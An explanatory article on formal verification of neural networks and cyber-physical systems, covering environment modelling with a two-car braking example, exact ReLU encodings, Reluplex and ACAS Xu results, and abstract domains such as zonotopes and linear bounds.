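# Representing environments and neural networks for formal verification

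## What a verifier needs: a system, an environment and a property

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement, or finding a case in which it fails. The program that does this, called a verifier, covers every case that a mathematical description of the system allows, even when there are infinitely many, whereas testing covers only the cases somebody tries. One of the field's main branches, model checking, dates from 1981, when Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Joseph Sifakis in France independently wrote its founding papers. Their *Turing Lecture* describes it as an algorithm for checking an abstract model, such as a hardware or software design, against a formal specification. Researchers have since applied formal verification to neural networks and to the cars, aircraft and robots that contain them.

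A verifier proves statements about the mathematical description, which somebody has to write. If that description leaves out something that happens in reality, the system can fail even though the proof is correct.

### The three inputs

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2020), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, set out the usual arrangement. A verifier takes three inputs:

- the system model *S*, a mathematical description of the thing under verification;
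- the environment model *E*, a mathematical description of everything outside the system that can affect it;
- the property *Φ* (the Greek letter phi), a precise statement that the verifier tries to prove or refute, which many writers call the specification.

The question for the verifier is whether *S* satisfies *Φ* in *E*.

Their example is an automatic emergency brake. *S* comprises a camera, a neural network that detects and classifies objects in the camera's images, a controller that decides when to brake, and the mechanics of the car. *E* comprises other vehicles, pedestrians and objects on the road, and also the driver, who sits inside the car but is not part of the braking system. *Φ* is the property that the moving car keeps a safe distance from every other agent and object. *Introspective Environment Modeling* (Seshia, 2019) depicts the connection between *S* and *E* as a loop.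 Sensors carry information from the environment into the system, and actuators (brakes, steering, motors) carry the system's decisions back out, which changes what the camera records next.

The neural network in such a system is a mathematical function, which turns a list of numbers (the brightness of each pixel, for instance) into another list of numbers (a score for "pedestrian", a score for "vehicle"). It does this in layers. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write layer *i* as

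$$\mathbf{z}_i = \sigma_i(\mathbf{W}_i \mathbf{z}_{i-1} + \mathbf{b}_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_{i-1}$ is the list of numbers that arrives from the previous layer. The layer multiplies it by a table of weights $\mathbf{W}_i$, adds a list of constants $\mathbf{b}_i$, and applies a simple operation $\sigma_i$ to each result. The most common operation in verification research is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Training sets the weights and constants. The ReLUs let the network represent very complicated functions. Without them, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single multiplication and addition.

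A verifier can also check a network by itself. The property then takes the form "for every input in the set $\mathcal{X}$, the output lies in the set $\mathcal{Y}$". In a common case, $\mathcal{X}$ contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most some small amount in each pixel, and $\mathcal{Y}$ contains every output in which the correct label has the highest score. Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the entire environment model. It contains the inputs the network may receive, and the proof does not cover any others.

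### Proof, counterexample, unknown

Seshia and colleagues describe a verifier that returns "yes" or "no". With a "no" it usually supplies a counterexample, a run of the system that violates the property, and some tools also supply a checkable proof with a "yes". In practice the algorithm may reach no conclusion, and Liu and colleagues list "unknown" as a third result alongside "holds" and "violated".

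The scoring rules of the field's annual competition show how practitioners value the three results. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, got nothing for "unknown" or for running out of time, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers do not generally know the right answers in advance. When two tools disagreed, they put the burden of proof on the tool that reported a violation, because a counterexample is easy to check. They ran the network on the counterexample's input and looked at the output.

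A verifier is sound if it never claims to have proved a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question of its kind with a proof or a genuine counterexample. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, explains that a sound verifier misses no violations and a complete one raises no false alarms. All the methods that Liu and colleagues cover are sound, but some give up completeness for speed. Soundness in this sense is a property of the algorithm, and *SoundnessBench* (2024) warns that bugs in the code can still make a verifier's results unsound.

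Verifiers lose completeness mostly through approximation. An over-approximation is a model that contains every real behaviour and possibly some impossible ones. An under-approximation contains only some of the real behaviours. A very small network is enough to show the effect. Let it take one number *x* between −1 and 1 and compute

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

which is simply the size of *x* without its sign. The true output never exceeds 1. A fast verifier might look at each ReLU separately, note that each can be anything from 0 to 1, and conclude that *y* lies between 0 and 2. That range is an over-approximation of the reachable set, meaning all the values that the output can actually take. If the property is "*y* is at most 2.5", the verifier proves it, and the proof is good, since the true range lies inside the computed one. If the property is "*y* is at most 1.5", the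 verifier finds an apparent violation at *y* = 2. To produce it, *x* would have to be 1 and −1 at once. This is a spurious counterexample, a violation that exists in the model but cannot happen in reality. The property is true, and this verifier cannot show it without a closer look.

An under-approximation errs in the opposite direction. If we test only *x* = 0, 0.5 and 1, any output above the limit is a real violation, but finding none proves nothing about the other values of *x*.

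The same holds for the model of the environment. A proof against an over-approximate *E* carries over to the real surroundings, because *E* covers them, but a counterexample may be spurious. With an under-approximate *E*, a counterexample is real, but a proof may not hold in the real surroundings. Both statements assume that the model of the system is accurate. A sound verifier does not protect against a wrong *E*, because soundness guarantees only that its results are true for the *E* it was given.

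### Two cars, three environments

Two cars drive one behind the other in a single lane, both at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The system *S* is the following car. When the lead car brakes, *S* holds its speed for a 1-second reaction time, then brakes at 5 m/s² until it stops. The environment *E* is the lead car. The property *Φ* is that *S* never hits the lead car.

While it reacts, the follower covers 20 × 1 = 20 m. A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from a speed *v* covers *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops, which for the follower is 400/10 = 40 m. The follower therefore needs 60 m in total to stop. The lead car also moves forward as it brakes, which reduces the gap the follower must leave by the same distance. In all the cases below, the follower is at least as fast as the lead car from the moment the lead car brakes, so the gap never grows, and comparing where the two cars stop is enough.

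| Hardest braking that *E* allows the lead car | Distance the lead car covers | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| No limit: it may stop instantly | 0 m | 60 − 0 = 60 m |
| 8 m/s² | 400/16 = 25 m | 60 − 25 = 35 m |
| 5 m/s² | 400/10 = 40 m | 60 − 40 = 20 m |

Suppose the follower keeps a gap of 40 m. With the first environment model, the verifier returns a counterexample in which the lead car stops instantly and the follower runs into it at about 14 m/s. With the second, it returns a proof with 5 m to spare, and with the third, a proof with 20 m to spare. The follower and the property are the same in all three cases, so the results differ only because of *E*.

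The calculation is a special case of a rule from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. They call their framework Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Their minimum gap is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\mathrm{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\mathrm{acc}})^2}{2a_{\mathrm{rear}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\mathrm{front}}}\right)$$

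where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the reaction time, $a_{\mathrm{acc}}$ is the hardest that the rear car may accelerate before it reacts, $a_{\mathrm{rear}}$ is the least braking it then applies, and $a_{\mathrm{front}}$ is the most that the front car may apply. The table sets $a_{\mathrm{acc}}$ to zero. If the follower may instead speed up at 3.5 m/s² during its second of reaction, the 35 m gap grows to 52 m, so the system model needs as much care as the environment model.

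A verifier cannot determine which row of the table is right, because that depends on real traffic. According to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, if there were no limit on the lead car's braking, every driver would have to treat the car in front as if it stood still, and traffic could not flow normally. They concede that if the front car brakes harder than the assumed limit, the proof no longer holds and there might be an accident. They suggest that regulators choose the values. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, the notes to a software library that implements the rules, uses 8 m/s² as its starting value because German driving schools teach it as a rule of thumb. The same notes state that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s². At that rate the lead car stops in about 17 m and the safe gap is about 43 m, so a follower proved safe at 40 m under the 8 m/s² model would hit the lead car at nearly 6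 m/s. The 8 m/s² model is therefore an under-approximation for such cars. No brakes can stop a car instantly, as the instant-stop model assumes, but a lead car that runs into a stationary lorry comes close.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved the car-following rule with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix software decisions with continuous motion. Their lead car has no driver model. The formal program gives its acceleration an arbitrary value and discards every run in which that value falls outside the permitted range, so the proof must hold for every style of driving within the limits. The main argument is that, at every step, the point where the rear car could stop is no further along the road than the point where the front car could stop. The braking limit is a symbol in the theorem, so somebody has to supply the number, and Strauss and Mitsch say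 that a safety proof does not establish whether the model represents useful real driving.

### Why open roads are harder than circuits

Verification first succeeded where *E* was small and people had written it down. Seshia and colleagues give two examples: cache coherence protocols, the rules by which a computer keeps several copies of the same memory consistent, and device drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls hardware. In both, the environment can influence the system only through a well-defined interface. *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006) describes Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier, which includes models of the operating system and of the driver's environment. Driver bugs caused 85% of system crashes in Windows XP. The calls between a driver and an operating system follow rules that engineers can list, whereas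 nobody can list everything that may appear on a road.

Seshia and colleagues call this the problem of unknown variables. In his 2019 paper, Seshia separates three degrees of ignorance, which the two cars can illustrate. If the modeller knows how the lead car moves but not how hard it can brake, only a parameter is missing, and measurement can supply a value or a range. If the lead car might also reverse or swerve by no known rule, the dynamics are missing. If a cyclist might enter the lane, the model lacks a variable, and adjusting the lead car's braking cannot make up for it. Missing variables can also make a property impossible to monitor. For example, no monitor can check that a car keeps clear of every object when some objects are unknown, so Seshia replaces this requirement with a weaker one about the objects that the sensors detect within a short span of time. The weaker requirement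 is adequate only if the sensors miss nothing that matters. He also proposes using algorithms to find which assumptions about the environment a given system depends on.

Software can learn some of the missing rules by experiment. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes a system that explores an unfamiliar puzzle-like environment, infers its rules, and proves statements from them in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Lean guarantees that the conclusions follow from the learned rules, but only further interaction can show whether those rules fit the environment. The demonstrations so far have discrete actions and immediate, observable feedback, and they lack the chance events and hidden state found on a road.

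A modeller who knows what to include in the environment must still decide how much detail to give it. Traditionally, modellers let the environment do anything within a few constraints, as Strauss and Mitsch do with the lead car. This works well for a single car in a single lane. In city traffic, the same approach would let every pedestrian step into the road at every moment, and Seshia and colleagues expect this to produce so many spurious counterexamples that verification becomes useless in practice. The alternative is to assign probabilities to behaviours, which requires data. Probabilities estimated from data are uncertain, so the model must also represent that uncertainty, or the verifier will treat the estimates as exact.

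People are the hardest part of the environment to describe. Researchers have modelled them as free to choose any action within limits, modelled them as random processes, and trained models on recorded behaviour. Human behaviour varies too much for any of these approaches to be safe by default, and a model learned from data also depends on the quality of the data and on which features of a situation its designers chose to include. These problems have persisted since the first version of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* appeared in 2016. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026), a research agenda for robots and other AI systems that act physically, still lists open-world conditions, human interaction and imperfect perception among its main challenges.

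The first difficulty with the network is the size of its input. The two-car calculation needs only two speeds and a gap. The camera image in the emergency-braking example has 1000 × 600 pixels with three colour values each, or 1.8 million numbers, and the count of possible images has more than four million digits. Almost all of these images are noise that no camera would record, but no formula separates the realistic ones from the rest. It is hard to state what the network should do for the same reason, because a formal definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels may be impossible to write. Seshia and colleagues recommend stating the property for the whole car, as a distance to keep, and deriving from it what the network must get right. The verifier therefore needs a model of the car and the road even when only the network is in doubt.

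The networks for this task had up to 60 million parameters. Some learning systems also keep changing after deployment, so a proof about their current weights does not cover later ones. While the weights stay fixed, however, a network can be described completely, unlike a road, because every weight is a number in a file and every layer is an equation of the form given above.

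## Writing a neural network as exact constraints

Each layer of a trained network is an equation, so a verifier can combine these equations with constraints for the range of permitted inputs and the negation of the property being verified. It then searches for values that satisfy all of them at once. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property is true for every permitted input. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) defines the problem this way.

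The multiplications by fixed weights and the additions inside a layer are linear, and algorithms such as the simplex method solve large systems of linear constraints quickly. The ReLU is not linear, because its graph bends at zero. But it is linear on each side of the bend, so a choice between two linear cases describes it exactly.

### Two cases for every neuron

Let *z* be the number that enters a ReLU and *h* the number that leaves it, so that *h* = max(0, *z*). The neuron is in one of two states:

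- active, with *z* ≥ 0 and *h* = *z*;
- inactive, with *z* ≤ 0 and *h* = 0.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver looks for solutions to logical combinations of equations and inequalities, so it accepts this either-or condition directly. It picks a state for one neuron, adds the linear constraints for that state, and continues with the next neuron. When the constraints contradict one another, it goes back and tries the other state.

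A mixed-integer solver works with linear constraints in which some of the variables must be whole numbers, so the choice has to become arithmetic. Suppose that *z* always lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*. The encoding adds a switch *a*, which is either 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,a, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1-a)$$

The neuron is active when *a* = 1. The last inequality then becomes *h* ≤ *z*, which together with *h* ≥ *z* gives *h* = *z*, and *h* ≥ 0 makes *z* non-negative. The third inequality becomes *h* ≤ *u*, which already holds. The neuron is inactive when *a* = 0. The third inequality then becomes *h* ≤ 0, so *h* = 0, and *h* ≥ *z* makes *z* zero or negative. The last inequality becomes *z* ≥ *l*, which already holds. At *z* = 0, both settings are possible and give *h* = 0.

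Researchers call a neuron stable if its input cannot change sign. If *l* is at least zero, the encoding contains only *h* = *z*, and if *u* is at most zero, it contains only *h* = 0. Only unstable (or undecided) neurons, with *l* below zero and *u* above it, need a switch.

### A two-neuron network, proved by cases

Write *h*₁ and *h*₂ for the outputs of the two neurons in the small network of the previous section:

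$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

The inputs to the two ReLUs are *x* and −*x*. Both range from −1 to 1, so *l* = −1 and *u* = 1 for each neuron. The full encoding is

$$-1 \le x \le 1, \qquad y = h_1 + h_2, \qquad a_1, a_2 \in \{0,1\}$$

$$h_1 \ge 0, \quad h_1 \ge x, \quad h_1 \le a_1, \quad h_1 \le x + (1 - a_1)$$

$$h_2 \ge 0, \quad h_2 \ge -x, \quad h_2 \le a_2, \quad h_2 \le -x + (1 - a_2)$$

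To prove *y* ≤ 1, the verifier adds *y* > 1 and looks for a solution. Two switches allow four cases.

| *a*₁ | *a*₂ | Inputs that fit | Output | Can *y* exceed 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 ≤ *x* ≤ 1 | *y* = *x* | No |
| 0 | 1 | −1 ≤ *x* ≤ 0 | *y* = −*x* | No |
| 1 | 1 | *x* = 0 only | *y* = 0 | No |
| 0 | 0 | *x* = 0 only | *y* = 0 | No |

No case has a solution, so the property is true. The fast verifier of the previous section could not show this, but the exact encoding can because the same *x* appears in both sets of constraints.

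Each line of the table also comes with a short proof. In the first case, the constraints include *x* ≤ 1, and *y* > 1 implies *x* > 1. Adding the two inequalities gives 1 < 1. Whenever a system of linear constraints has no solution, some weighted sum of the constraints gives a contradiction like this one. Gokavarapu proposes storing the weights for every closed case so that a separate program can check the proof by simple arithmetic.

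### Why the number of cases can double with each neuron

Each undecided neuron has two possible states, so *n* of them have 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. A solver doesn't have to check most of these separately. In the small network, two of the four combinations fit only a single input, and in larger networks many fit no input at all. If a solver finds a contradiction after fixing the states of five neurons, it can discard every combination that includes those five states, but its worst-case running time is still exponential in *n*.

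Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that this is not merely a weakness of known methods, because deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property made of linear constraints is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Here, the verifier only has to run the network on the counterexample. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

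The argument builds a network out of a logic puzzle. The puzzle, known as 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false makes every clause in a list true, where each clause has the form "*p* or *q* or not *r*". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not *r*" is 1 − *r*. A single ReLU then evaluates a clause:

$$c = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - (p + q + (1 - r))\big)$$

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one of its three parts is true and 0 otherwise. The last layer adds the results, so the sum equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true. A verifier that could quickly find an input that produces that sum could therefore quickly solve the puzzle.

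The network's inputs may be any numbers from 0 to 1, so the construction also has to exclude the values in between. Katz and colleagues add a component to do this, but the printed version fails because it accepts an input of 0.5. Requiring *p* − ReLU(2*p* − 1) to be zero fixes the problem. This quantity is zero at *p* = 0 and *p* = 1 and positive everywhere between, so only true and false remain.

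The construction now also serves as a test for verifiers. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 100 networks built from random puzzles with up to 100 variables. Half of the puzzles have a solution, and the organisers know which ones.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest possible networks, and trained networks may be much easier. The difficulty also depends on how the function is written. For example, a neuron whose input *z* lies between 1 and 3 is always active and passes *z* on unchanged. The expression 2 + ReLU(*z* − 2) − ReLU(2 − *z*) gives the same output for every *z*, but it contains two undecided neurons. Relusplitter, another benchmark in the 2026 competition, deliberately turns stable neurons into undecided ones without changing what the network computes, which makes the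 same property harder to prove.

### Why tight limits matter

The limits *l* and *u* usually come from a quick approximate calculation of the range each neuron can reach. Any limits that contain the true range give a correct encoding, but loose limits make it slower to solve, partly because a stable neuron may look undecided and receive a switch it does not need.

The other reason is how mixed-integer solvers work. They begin by letting every switch take any value between 0 and 1, because this makes the problem purely linear. If this looser version has no solution, the proof is finished. Otherwise the solver fixes a switch at 0, then at 1, and repeats the test for each.

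With fractions allowed, the four inequalities permit *h* to rise as high as

$$\frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

In the small network, when *l* = −1 and *u* = 1, *h*₁ is at most (*x* + 1)/2 and *h*₂ is at most (1 − *x*)/2. These upper bounds add up to 1, so the solver proves *y* ≤ 1 without fixing any switches. If the limits were −2 and 2, the upper bounds would add up to 2 and the solver would have to go through cases. With limits of −100 and 100, they would add up to 100 and the first step would be useless.

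An early comparison by Katz and colleagues is weak evidence against mixed-integer solving with tight limits, because the mixed-integer encoding used one very large constant in place of *l* and *u*. They gave general-purpose solvers eight simple problems about two aircraft networks, with four hours for each. Of the SMT solvers, CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSAT solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial mixed-integer solver, solved three, each in about a second, and ran out of time on the rest. According to its logs, Gurobi was fast whenever it did not have to split into cases.

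### Reluplex: postponing the choice

Reluplex, the method Katz and colleagues introduced, answered all eight questions, taking between 2 and 93 seconds for each. It extends the simplex method, which starts from a trial value for every variable and repairs violated constraints one after another. For each neuron, Reluplex keeps separate variables for the input and output of the ReLU function, and temporarily allows their values to violate that function.

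Their worked example has the same equations as the small network above. The question is whether some *x* between 0 and 1 gives a *y* between 0.5 and 1. The search starts with all variables at zero and runs as follows.

1. *y* is too small, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5.
2. Now *y* no longer equals *h*₁ + *h*₂, so it raises *h*₁ to 0.5.
3. The first neuron now has an output of 0.5 and an input of 0, which no ReLU allows. The algorithm raises the input to 0.5.
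4. That input is *x*, so *x* becomes 0.5 and the second neuron's input becomes −0.5. Its output is already 0, as it should be.

Every constraint is satisfied, and the algorithm never had to choose a state for either neuron. When repairs don't satisfy every constraint, Reluplex splits on a neuron. In the experiments, it did this after repairing the same neuron five times. After each split, it recalculated the limits on other neurons, which often showed that those neurons were stable. Katz and colleagues often found that they needed to split on only about 10% of the neurons.

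### ACAS Xu

The networks in these experiments came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first computed a table of the best manoeuvre for each situation. The table took more than 2 GB of memory, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so they trained 45 small networks to approximate it in less than 3 MB. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the two aircraft reach the same height (nine values). It has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one each for weak and strong turns to either side, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

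Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which left the situations in between untested. Katz and colleagues instead wrote ten properties, each with a range for every input. The first property covers intruders more than about 17 km away that fly at 18 m/s or less while the system's own aircraft flies at 349 m/s or more. It requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay at or below 1,500. The table below gives some of the 2017 results, with times summed over all the networks concerned.

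| Property | Result in 2017 | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, slow intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks | 7.8 hours |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5.4 hours |
| Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 network | 50 hours |
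| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Unfinished for 1 network | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Violated by 1 network | 11 hours |

The first row took about 1.5 million case splits, a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations for each network. These proofs hold only up to rounding error because the program used floating-point arithmetic.

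The counterexample in the last row was a real fault, because the network disagreed with the table it was meant to imitate. Signs of the discrepancy had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring option for a distant, slow intruder, and 35 of the 36 networks tested violated it. The developers judged this behavior acceptable because the networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice, which the property had not allowed for.

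The same ten properties are still used as a benchmark. In the 2026 competition, tools had to check the first four on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. This made 186 questions, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools answered all 186, including everything left unfinished in 2017, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Faster hardware explains part of the improvement, since all three tools ran on machines with graphics processors. Better approximate limits explain another part. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant that searches for counterexamples and computes limits but never splits into cases, answered 92 of the questions.

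ACAS Xu is unusually convenient to verify because it has only five inputs, each with a clear physical meaning, whereas the camera in the emergency-braking example supplies 1.8 million numbers. The properties also concern only the advice. Proving that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision requires a model of how both aircraft move, and Katz and colleagues left that proof to later work.

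### Using fewer switches

For years, exact encodings used one switch for every undecided neuron. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) shows that some of these switches are unnecessary. The name stands for Sign-Absolute Reformulation Theory, which is based on the identity ReLU(*z*) = (*z* + |*z*|)/2.

When a solver minimises the output, a neuron in the last hidden layer with a positive output weight needs only the two inequalities *h* ≥ 0 and *h* ≥ *z*. Minimising the output lowers *h* to the larger of 0 and *z*, which is the ReLU value. If the weight is negative, minimising the output raises *h* instead, and only the constraints with the switch limit how far it can rise. When the solver maximises the output, the neurons with negative weights are the ones that need no switch.

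Both weights in the small network are +1, so a proof that *y* ≥ 0 needs no switches, while the encoding for *y* ≤ 1 keeps both. A verifier that computes the lower and upper limits of an output needs each neuron's switch in only one of the two calculations, which halves the layer's total number of switches.

The saving applies only to the last hidden layer. Neurons in earlier layers affect the output through other neurons, and Xu and colleagues prove that these neurons' switches must stay unless P = NP. The researchers recover some of the benefit by working through the network one layer at a time. To find the limits of a neuron in the middle, the solver can leave out everything after it, so the layer just before it serves as the last hidden layer for that calculation.

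The experiments compared the new encoding with the standard one on ten combinations of network and input range, with 100 images for each. The networks had between 250 and 1,800 neurons and classified handwritten digits or small photographs. The time limit was 2,000 seconds.

- Among the questions that each encoding finished, the average time fell by 10.0% to 34.4%.
- With unfinished questions counted at the full 2,000 seconds, it fell by 1.8% to 23.5%.
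- The new encoding finished between one and six more questions out of every 100.

The first figure probably understates the gain, because the new encoding's average includes a few hard questions that never finished under the standard one. With the limit raised to 20,000 seconds, seven hard questions took 21% to 61% less time under the new encoding. On the largest network, however, 78 of the 100 questions ran out of time, compared with 79 under the standard encoding. Halving the switches in one layer speeds up exact verification, but the number of cases still grows exponentially with the number of remaining undecided neurons.

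### Operations that do not fit

The method works for any operation whose graph consists of finitely many straight pieces. The leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small number instead of replacing them with zero, has two pieces. Hard tanh, which limits its input to between −1 and 1, has three, and Xu and colleagues write it exactly as (|*x* + 1| − |*x* − 1|)/2. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several numbers, can be written with ReLUs because max(*p*, *q*) = *p* + ReLU(*q* − *p*).

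Smooth curves have no exact encoding of this kind. The ordinary tanh and the sigmoid, both S-shaped, bend everywhere, so no finite number of straight pieces can reproduce them. Using a different kind of solver does not solve this problem in general. Xu and colleagues conclude from Richardson's 1969 theorem that exact questions mixing arithmetic with such functions are generally undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer all of them.

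The method also cannot exactly encode the multiplication of two computed numbers, because the result is not linear in both. It therefore cannot exactly encode transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Their attention layers multiply computed numbers together and also use softmax, a smooth function that turns scores into proportions. The 2026 competition included transformers for image recognition, but Ladner and colleagues describe models with only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, which their designers had made small because transformers are so hard to verify. For all these operations, verifiers use upper and lower limits instead of exact equations.

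## Enclosing a network in a simpler model

Exact encodings become too slow as the number of undecided neurons grows. For larger networks, verifiers compute a simpler set that over-approximates the possible outputs, so some counterexamples may be spurious. The same calculations also provide the limits *l* and *u* that the exact encodings need.

Researchers call a family of such sets an abstract domain. The domain determines what the program stores about each layer and how it updates that information at a linear step and at a ReLU. The small network *y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) shows how the common domains differ. Its true output is the absolute value of *x*. As before, *x* lies between −1 and 1, and *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the outputs of the two neurons.

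### Intervals

The simplest domain stores a lower and an upper limit for every neuron. At a linear layer, the program multiplies the limits by the weights and adds the results, swapping lower and upper wherever a weight is negative. For example, if *p* lies between 0 and 1 and *q* between 2 and 3, then *p* − 2*q* lies between −6 and −3. At a ReLU, the program applies the function to both limits, so a range from −1 to 1 becomes a range from 0 to 1. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

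Intervals lose all relations between neurons, so the fast verifier in the first section could only place *y* between 0 and 2. Even without a ReLU, interval arithmetic gives *x* − *x* a range from −2 to 2, although the answer is always 0. In a deep network, every layer starts with ranges that are already too wide and widens them further.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps some of these relations. It consists of a centre **c** and a list of directions **g**₁, **g**₂, …, called generators:

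$$\Big\{\, \mathbf{c} + \sum_j \beta_j\, \mathbf{g}_j \;:\; -1 \le \beta_j \le 1 \,\Big\}$$

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as the set of points reached by starting at the centre and moving along each generator by any amount from −1 to 1. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), Girard introduced zonotopes in 2005 to check systems that mix software with continuous motion, and Gehr and colleagues first applied them to neural networks in 2018.

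Linear layers cause no loss of precision. The program multiplies the centre and every generator by the weights and adds the constants to the centre. In the small network, *x* is β₁ and −*x* is −β₁. Both use the same coefficient, so *x* − *x* is exactly 0.

An undecided ReLU does cause a loss, because its bent graph does not fit the formula. The program encloses the graph in a band between two parallel lines and adds a new generator for the height of the band:

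$$h = \lambda z + \mu + \mu\,\beta_{\text{new}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{u}{u-l}, \qquad \mu = \frac{-ul}{2(u-l)}$$

With limits of −1 and 1, λ is 1/2 and μ is 1/4, which gives

$$h_1 = \tfrac{x}{2} + \tfrac14 + \tfrac{\beta_2}{4}, \qquad h_2 = -\tfrac{x}{2} + \tfrac14 + \tfrac{\beta_3}{4}, \qquad y = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{\beta_2 + \beta_3}{4}$$

The two *x* terms cancel, so *y* lies between 0 and 1. This is the true range.

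For a single neuron, however, the zonotope can be worse than an interval. At *x* = −1 the band allows *h*₁ to be −0.5, although a ReLU never returns a negative number. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) notes that a zonotope is always symmetric about its centre, so it fits the ReLU's bent line poorly. The description also grows by one generator for each undecided neuron. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* recommends removing some generators during the calculation to keep it fast, but removing them makes the set larger.

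### Star sets and linear bounds

The tightest enclosure of a single undecided ReLU that uses only straight lines is a triangle:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, from height 0 at *z* = *l* to height *u* at *z* = *u*. Mixed-integer solvers obtain the same line when they let a switch take fractional values. Between its ends, the graph lies below the line, and the gap is widest at *z* = 0, where it equals −*ul*/(*u* − *l*). This is 0.5 for limits of −1 and 1 but only 0.09 for limits of −0.1 and 1, so a neuron that is almost stable contributes little error.

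A star set stores the whole triangle. Like a zonotope, it has a centre and generators, but its coefficients can be subject to any linear constraints, not just limits of −1 and 1. Linear layers work as they do for zonotopes. At an undecided ReLU, the program can add a coefficient for *h* and the three inequalities above, or it can cut the star in two at *z* = 0 and continue with both parts. Cutting is exact but can double the number of stars at every neuron. For the small network, the triangles give |*x*| ≤ *y* ≤ 1. However, the program has to solve an optimisation problem with linear constraints to find the limits of any neuron.

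Linear bounds avoid this problem by storing only one line above and one below each neuron's output. The upper line is the triangle's upper edge. The lower line is *h* ≥ *αz*, where *α* is any number from 0 to 1. CROWN, the best-known method of this kind, starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each neuron with one of its lines until only the network's inputs remain. To find an upper limit on the output, it uses the upper line for neurons with a positive weight and the lower line for those with a negative weight. In the small network, the two upper lines again add up to 1, so *y* ≤ 1.

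Because CROWN keeps only one lower line per neuron, the choice of *α* matters. Setting *α* = 0 for both neurons gives *y* ≥ 0, while setting *α* = 1 for the first and 0 for the second gives *y* ≥ *x*, which allows values down to −1. Both are true, but only the first proves that *y* is never negative. An extension called α-CROWN adjusts all the slopes automatically to make the final limit as tight as possible.

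The table compares what each form allows at two inputs.

| Form | What the program stores | *y* at *x* = 0 | *y* at *x* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact network | Every equation | 0 | 1 |
| Intervals | Two limits per neuron | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Zonotope | A centre and generators | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Star set | A centre, generators and linear constraints | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Linear bounds (*α* = 0) | A line above and a line below each neuron | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

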